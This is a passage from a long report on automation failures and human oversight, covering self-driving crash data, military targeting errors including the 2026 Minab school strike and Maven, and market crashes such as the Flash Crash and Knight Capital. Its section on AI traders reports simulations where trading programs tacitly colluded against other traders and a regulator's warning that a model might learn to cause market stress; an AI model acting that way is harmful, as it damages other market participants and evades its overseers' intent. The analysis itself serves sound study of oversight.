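The IIHS researchers counted 50 crashes involving Cruise's cars and ten involving those of Zoox, which Amazon owns. Neither company's mileage was available, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates comparable with Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. About 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough to count, compared with 18% of Waymo's. That could mean that Cruise's cars had worse crashes or fewer minor ones.

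Raw accident counts mislead when a fleet is growing. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but its crash rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The federal data also do not distinguish remote workers who steer a car from those who only answer its queries. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about companies' use of remote workers. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage each month, broken down by place and by whether a person was supervising. They also warn that reading every crash report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, which should reduce the number about minor scrapes.

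Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all claim that their technology is safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin. An investigation does not show that the car is dangerous. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and Tesla's claim cannot be checked without Tesla's mileage.

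## Investigations of military errors and near misses

Armed forces publish nothing comparable to the mileage figures Waymo publishes, so outsiders cannot calculate how often military systems go wrong. The public mostly learns about these systems from investigations of deaths and near misses. Investigators can often establish what the machine reported, what the people around it knew and who made the decision, but it is harder to determine what would have happened if the work had been divided differently between people and machine.

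### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, in charge of a new satellite system that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch, then four more, and rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, though he could not launch anything himself. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the satellites' sensors.

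Petrov explained his reasons to David Hoffman of the Washington Post in *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999). He had learned in training that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Soviet ground radars, run by a different command centre, showed no sign of an attack. In 2013 he told Pavel Aksenov of the BBC that operators checking the satellite data had seen no missiles either. Even so, he put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50.

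His gut feeling therefore rested partly on facts he could list, and the small number of missiles was strong evidence by itself. Suppose an alarm like this had a 10% chance of being real, that one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, and that half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance of a real attack then falls to

(0.1 × 0.02)/(0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.4%

The result depends on the guess that small attacks are rare. If the Americans had planned a small, fast strike on the Soviet leadership, Petrov's best reason for thinking the alarm was false would have misled him.

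The radars were a better check, but they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so real missiles would have appeared on them only some minutes after the satellite warning. Petrov reported a false alarm before he could be certain. By his own account, he knew he was right only when nothing had happened 23 minutes later.

If the satellite system had sent its warning straight to the Soviet leadership, Petrov could not have stopped the warning. A strike would still have required the leaders' order, and nobody knows whether they would have waited for the radars to confirm the attack. A designer could also have automated much of what Petrov did with a rule that treats a satellite warning as real only once the radars confirm it. In a real attack, that rule would delay the response by several minutes.

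American officers made a similar check in November 1979, when exercise data got into a live computer, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. They consulted the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. The two cases are better evidence for having a second source of information than for trusting intuition.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and other data to track aircraft, had recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

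Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recordings. They found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, and they thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

The airliner had taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. It was 27 minutes late, and the sailor who checked the airline timetable failed to match it to a flight. The ship's crew also picked up a code that Iranian fighters used. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport, because a sailor had left his equipment set to the airport's distance while the airliner flew on. Once somebody had called the airliner an F-14, others seem to have interpreted new readings to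 fit that identification. The ship was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Not everyone made the same mistake. The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate nearby, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

Aegis left identification to the crew and gave them little help. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its altitude from a smaller display and compare it with earlier readings. Fogarty's team recommended looking at ways to show this on the large screens. A computer can subtract one altitude from another even when the crew are frightened, which supports Arkin's argument that a machine need not distort new information to fit prior expectations.

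Full automation might not have saved the airliner. A system that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared it, but one that fired at any aircraft that took off from a military airfield and ignored radio warnings might have shot it down sooner.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence crews believed incorrect information from their computers. On 23 March, an American battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

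The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no wider picture of the traffic overhead. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

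On 2 April, a Patriot computer showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The missiles hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. The officers apparently believed the battery would not fire without their order, but they could at most have stopped the launch.

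The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the Patriot batteries had worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. It considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries may therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A one-in-a-million mistake would happen five times on average in five million observations. Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft and nine were against ballistic missiles, even though the system almost never engaged the friendly aircraft it observed.

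Requiring crews to get confirmation from a second source before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile would probably have saved the Tornado. If the missile were real, the delay could kill the crew. The risk was worth taking in Iraq, where the enemy's air force never took off, but it might not be against a stronger opponent.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account of how this happened is Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, available in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

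Bloomberg puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International's figure is 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media report 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died. Human Rights Watch cites that figure in *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) and matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. In March the US government had not confirmed any toll, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

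The mistake began years before the attack:

1. American intelligence recorded a compound in Minab as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The school stood on land that had been part of it.
2. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings.
3. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
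4. Before the war, staff fed the site into the Maven Smart System with its old label, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
5. The target went through several stages of human review, and commanders approved it.

Maven is a planning program made by Palantir, an American software company. It combines more than 150 sources of data, and according to Defense One (2026) it mainly generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage. With Maven, staff took minutes to do work on target lists that had once taken hours. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, described it as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

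The database was much older than the software that used it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Defense Intelligence Agency's main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, so this kind of error was already likely before Maven.

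People were involved throughout. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* quotes Cooper as saying in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". A target's reviewers normally include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high from one stage to the next.

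Reviewers who rely on the same record tend to make the same mistake, as do banks that share one credit model. If six reviewers each independently missed half of the errors, about 1.6% would get past all six, but as many as 50% could if all six trusted the same database entry.

### Humans, AI or both

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor in March, Albergotti (2026) reached a very different conclusion. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor that human analysts build lists of fixed targets over many years, and that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving ones. The analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, as well as public information about the school, including its entry in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because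 it can take in far more information than people can.

The officials cited in Bloomberg's report, which the Los Angeles Times carried, agree that the old record was a cause, but they also blame overreliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir denied this in a statement to Bloomberg, saying that it was not responsible for the accuracy of the intelligence or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

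The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Semafor's headline suggests. Maven may have done everything the contract required while staff relaxed because they believed it was doing more. In that case the software did not malfunction, but its presence still made the error more likely to go unnoticed. Albergotti is probably right that a careful computer search would have found the school. But the planning system already used AI and the strike still happened, so the technology was not enough without someone setting it up to look for this kind of problem.

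The case CNN reported in July 2026 is harder to attribute to over-trust. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old intelligence needed re-verifying, and commanders set them aside to move quickly. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to the CNN text carried by KEYT. A Bulgarian summary of the report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve any target with such an alert.

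If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a sound warning and people overrode it. Both stories could be true, since senior commanders may have dismissed warnings that more junior staff never saw but assumed Maven would provide. The published accounts do not show whether the alerts appeared in Maven itself. The sources are anonymous, and some may have reasons to blame the software, their commanders or staffing cuts.

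The alerts about old intelligence may have been too common to help much. CNN reported that much of the intelligence on the first targets was more than ten years old. If 500 of 1,000 records carried an alert, and five of those 500 sites had become civilian, a commander who approved all 500 would be right 99% of the time but would still order strikes on five civilian sites. An alert about a record's age cannot identify those five, so someone would have to check the flagged sites.

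The official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon had still not published them by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, although it had been almost complete for months. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

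### What could have stopped the strike

Removing the people would not have helped. A fully automatic system with the same database would probably have chosen the same building.

Removing the AI might not have helped either, because planners made a very similar mistake to the one at Minab in 1999, without Maven. In May of that year, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had confused the building with a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to prevent such mistakes still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target but that his concerns never reached senior officials.

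More staff with time to check would have had a better chance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. A review of this kind was not compulsory, and officials do not know whether it would have caught the error, but a basic check was affordable. If it takes ten minutes to compare a target with public maps and recent images, 1,000 targets take

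1,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 167 hours

Ten people working eight hours a day could finish in just over two days. One person would need about three weeks.

Military doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

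Connecting the databases would have shown the planners the analyst's 2019 note. Another option is to have the system keep any target with an old record off the list until someone has examined a recent image. People would still approve every strike, but they could not hurriedly approve one based only on an old record.

The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so any strike postponed by a veto might have helped the defenders. Analysts had therefore updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later. That order is sensible for finding missile launchers, but waiting a day to strike a building usually helps the defenders less than waiting to strike a launcher, because a building cannot move.

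### What Central Command changed

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies but gave no number.

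These changes only partly address the actual failure. Maven still cannot correct the main database, so an analyst who spots an error must get someone else to fix it, or the next planner may use the same faulty record. The new checks may also encourage the habit that Bloomberg's officials criticised. Staff wrongly expected Maven to find stale records before it had these checks, and now that they have good reason to expect it, they may look less carefully at the targets it does not flag.

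### Maven's accuracy and the number of strikes

In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. According to Air Force Times, Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The same article describes an experimental Air Force program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, although it gave a confidence score of 90%. These figures show how much distribution shift reduced the accuracy of such systems then, but engineers have had years to improve them. The figures also have little relevance to Minab, where everyone could see the building and the error was in its label.

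*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Dividing the one error at Minab by that total would not give Maven's error rate, because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many other strikes hit the wrong place. And if Maven supported nearly every strike, there are hardly any strikes without it in the same war for comparison.

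Faster planning can also increase the number of deaths while making each strike more accurate. A command that hits 300 targets a day and gets 1% wrong makes three mistakes. With better software it might get 0.5% wrong but hit 1,000 targets, which makes five. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the extra 700 strikes were worth carrying out, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### Somalia and Gaza

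*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, examines civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. It found that harm increased afterwards, with no evidence that AI reduced it.

The list of strikes that used Maven is secret, so Shabibi can compare the periods before and after Maven's arrival but cannot separate AI-aided strikes from others. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes rose. Both changes could have increased civilian deaths even without Maven. The evidence counts against confident claims that Maven made war safer, but it does not show that Maven made war more dangerous.

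One case in the analysis shows how a correct detection can lead to a disputed killing. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Without Maven, the men might have driven past unnoticed, but a person decided that the vehicle was a threat.

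For *Lavender* (+972 Magazine), Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Israel's war in Gaza. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. This check would catch the machine's error if the target was a woman, but almost never if it was the wrong man. A person formally approved each target, much like the loan officer who accepts every score within ten seconds.

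The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The army has not released records that would let outsiders test either version. The six officers' similar accounts are hard to dismiss, but the officers may not know how every unit worked, and the 90% figure comes from a check that nobody outside the army has seen.

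### The errors that become known

Cases like these are a biased sample of what happens when people supervise machines. Suppose a machine that helps a military make decisions is wrong 100 times. Supervisors catch 80 of the errors and miss 20, and journalists later uncover five of those 20. Anyone who studied only those five would conclude that supervisors never catch errors, although they caught 80% of them. Studying only famous rescues such as Petrov's would lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that supervisors always succeed.

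Averted disasters tend to stay hidden because there is no damage to report. If a lawyer removes a school from a target list, the public is unlikely to hear about it. Even Petrov's decision remained secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Cases in which machines prevent human mistakes also tend to go unreported, such as when a warship's software correctly shows an airliner climbing and the captain therefore holds fire.

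Whether an error that kills people comes to light depends on who they were and where they died. A satellite picture can show that a building has a playground, but proving that three men in a car at night were farm workers is much harder, especially if the army that killed them assumes that they were fighters. Errors involving schools and friendly aircraft are therefore easier to discover than errors involving adult men in enemy territory. The undiscovered errors could outnumber the discovered ones and may have different causes.

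Investigators also know the outcome, which makes some clues look more obvious than they were. It is unclear how much attention a busy planner should have given the analyst's 2019 note, which seems decisive now, because no published account gives the number of similar notes in the system or how many of them were wrong. The same uncertainty applies to the alerts that commanders set aside.

Armed forces could correct much of this bias by logging every target that a reviewer rejects and every alert that a commander dismisses, and by having independent analysts check a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody has complained about. A defence bill in Congress would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The report could explain one failure in detail, but the wider records would be needed to work out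 how often such failures happen.

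## Investigations of market and self-driving failures

Stock exchanges record the time of every order, and self-driving cars record what their sensors detect. Regulators can demand these records, and they have published far more about market and self-driving failures than the Pentagon has about Minab. Their reports often show, to the second, when a person could still have intervened. Like the military cases, these reports mostly cover failures that drew attention, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

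### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because investors worried about Greece's debts. They then dropped several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American markets, spent nearly five months working out why. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the drop began in E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

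1. At 2.32 pm, a fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. From 2.41 they started selling, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.
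3. In the 14 seconds after 2.45.13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%.
4. At 2.45.28, the exchange's computers stopped all trading in E-minis for five seconds. The price then began to recover.

The fund company's program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program tried to sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then tripled the volume by passing contracts among themselves, the program tried to sell 5,400, even though no more people wanted to own the contracts.

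The same company had made a sale of similar size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. Selling 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time and about 20 minutes on 6 May. A trader working by hand would almost certainly have slowed down as the price fell, but so would a program with a price limit.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trading accounts and concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the fall but made prices swing more. Two weeks after the crash, Terrence Duffy, the head of the company that runs the exchange, told the Senate that the company's staff had found no evidence of improper trading (Duffy, 2010). In 2015, however, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with trying to push the price down by placing large orders that he intended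 to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders added to the pressure on the market, but nobody has shown that they were necessary for the crash.

### What a trading halt can do

A halt stops trading for a set time. This breaks the loop in which a falling price causes more selling, and gives people time to look for news, fix a faulty program or decide to buy. The halt on 6 May seems to have worked. Duffy testified that E-minis reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of nearly 4%. He was defending his own company's safeguard, and the price might have recovered without it, but the fall stopped at the pause, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

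Five seconds is too short for most people to find out what is going on. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. After bad news a lower price may be correct, in which case a halt only delays it.

Uncoordinated halts can also do damage. As prices moved abnormally on 6 May, many firms' trading programs paused automatically so that staff could check the risks. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers and sellers from the market. Some orders could then be filled only at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and shares in well-known companies traded for a penny or for $100,000. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

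As Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes, American regulators responded by extending automatic halts to individual shares, at first when a share's price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Today's rules set a price band around each share's recent average, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, and until the next day if it falls 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Those halts gave investors time to think, but the news was bad, and prices kept falling for days.

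China fared worse with trading halts. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, when it was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then dropped the rule. Many observers thought it had encouraged investors to sell before a closure could trap them. The rule did create that incentive, but with only two such days it is hard to separate its effect from ordinary panic.

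### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight was installing new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. From 27 July, its technicians copied the software to the eight servers that sent orders to the market. One technician missed a server, and no one checked. That server still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The signal meant to start the new software also started Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades and had never retested the code, so Power Peg no longer stopped when it had filled an order.

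| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8.01 am | A Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. |
| 9.30 am | The market opened, and the eighth server started sending orders without stopping. |
| The next 45 minutes | From 212 small customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. |
| During those 45 minutes | Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This started Power Peg on those servers too. |
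| The end | Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. |

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute and making nearly 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have reviewed the trades one by one. But staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened to read an e-mail. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC said that a procedure for monitoring them, or a simple second check of the installation, could have prevented the loss.

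Senior staff saw that something was wrong at the opening. Large positions were building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it had no power to stop orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, so they grew on average by

$6.65 billion/2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

An automatic stop at the $2 million limit would therefore have triggered after about a second. That limit might have been too strict for ordinary days, but a stop at $100 million would still have triggered after only about 40 seconds.

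Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the newest software, which was a reasonable first guess because the system had failed on the day of a change, but it was wrong. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With such guidance, staff could have stopped the losses before they understood the cause.

Halting trading in individual shares would not have been enough. Knight was trading shares in 154 companies, but in only 37 of them did its trades dominate the market and the price move by more than 10%, so trading in most of the 154 would probably have continued.

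### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

At Citigroup's London trading business, a trader made a mistake and automatic controls stopped most of it. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

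*Final Notice* (2024), published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, explains why the trader did not notice the error. A data feed was down, so the system priced each unit at −1 and displayed a total of −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and did not look at other fields that showed the correct total.

At 8.56 am a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, divides the warnings into hard and soft blocks. The 65 hard blocks stopped orders, and the trader could not override them. The other 646 were soft blocks, which let the trader continue. The trader overrode all of these with a single click, then clicked "OK" on a final screen that showed a total of about $196 billion.

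| | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before reaching the trading program | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading program after it had started selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Not suspended when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

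Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, while the trader had approved everything the system allowed. The program also helped by spreading its sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had never installed it in London. That limit was nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would rarely stop a real trade. London had a soft limit of $100 million for the whole basket, which went off, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the system could not find the value.

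The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave and had handed the job to colleagues who usually dealt with outside clients. Those colleagues did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders, but phoned other desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling, without realising that their own bank was selling. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts. It e-mailed a warning at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the sale had stopped.

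The trader found the error at 9.07 by looking at a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of the intended bet in favour of shares. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9.10 and 30 seconds. As in the nuclear false alarms, a second source of information revealed an error that rechecking the first could not.

The regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in total, and the PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned the bank about its controls. In an earlier incident in 2018, a client wanted to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the trades should have cancelled out. An exchange's automatic limit rejected both orders. Staff got around the limit by splitting the purchase into two smaller orders and sending the first. Because their screen did not show that the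 purchase and sale belonged together, they did not see that the sale had failed too until after the auction had closed. The lone purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

### AI traders

The trading programs at Knight and Citigroup followed fixed rules. A program built on a language model could read the news and change its plans, so it might detect a price that made no sense. It might also make the same mistake as thousands of other copies of the model.

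Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tested language models in 2025 with an experiment that earlier researchers had run on finance professionals. In the experiment, traders take turns buying or selling an asset without knowing its true value. Each gets a private hint, which may be wrong, and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds if she follows the others against her own hint. The models relied on their own hints more than the professionals had, and herded less. They could also learn to herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit in a situation where herding was profitable.

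This result is reassuring about copying, but traders can also act alike without copying each other. Each model in the experiment received its own hint, but in a real market a thousand funds might give the same model the same headline and all sell independently. Testing for this risk would require giving every model the same information and measuring how often their mistakes coincide.

In 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira of the University of Florida simulated a share market in which language models traded. The models closely followed the strategies he gave them, whether or not these made money, much as the fund company's program had followed its instructions in the Flash Crash. Lopez-Lira warned that many models with similar instructions could react similarly and destabilise prices. In another simulation, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that simpler programs, which learned by trial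 and error, came to trade less aggressively against each other and so earned more at other traders' expense. No one had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Because both markets were artificial, the results show what can happen but give little evidence of how likely it is. The language models have since been replaced by more capable ones, which might be better at spotting implausible prices or might be more alike.

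In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on a few similar models could take similar positions and all sell in a crisis. It also warned that a model with enough freedom might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, pointed to the financial industry's dependence on a few AI suppliers. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened and asked for stress tests designed around AI.

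None of these warnings was based on a crash caused by language models. They still deserve attention because the Flash Crash showed that programs can drive prices down within seconds even when none of them malfunctions. A stress test could at least measure how similarly the models of different firms respond, which no firm can find out alone.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The times in the table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and from summaries of the investigation in Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

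| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but does not classify her as a pedestrian | Is looking down towards her phone |
| 1.5 | Plans to swerve around what it treats as a stationary object | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard | Is still looking down |
| About 1 | Is slowing only slightly | Looks up |
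| 0.2 | Sounds an alert | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians outside a crossing. A person might misidentify a dark shape too, but would probably remember which way it had been moving.

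Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking, including Volvo's built-in system, whenever the automation was driving. According to *Blind Spot*, developers had found that Uber's own emergency manoeuvres were erratic. That was a reason for caution, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. But disabling the braking left the operator as the only protection in an emergency, and the car did not warn her until it was too late. If it had braked hard as soon as it detected the danger, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect, it would have hit Herzberg at about 22 mph instead of 39, and many more pedestrians survive at the lower speed.

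An attentive operator could have done much better. At 45 mph, the car covers 20 metres a second, so Herzberg was about 112 metres away when the car detected her. Braking to a stop takes about

20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

That leaves the operator 83 metres, or about four seconds, to notice Herzberg and react. Drivers in the pooled takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average. The operator might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors detected her, but the NTSB found that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road. By the time the operator looked up, less than 20 metres remained.

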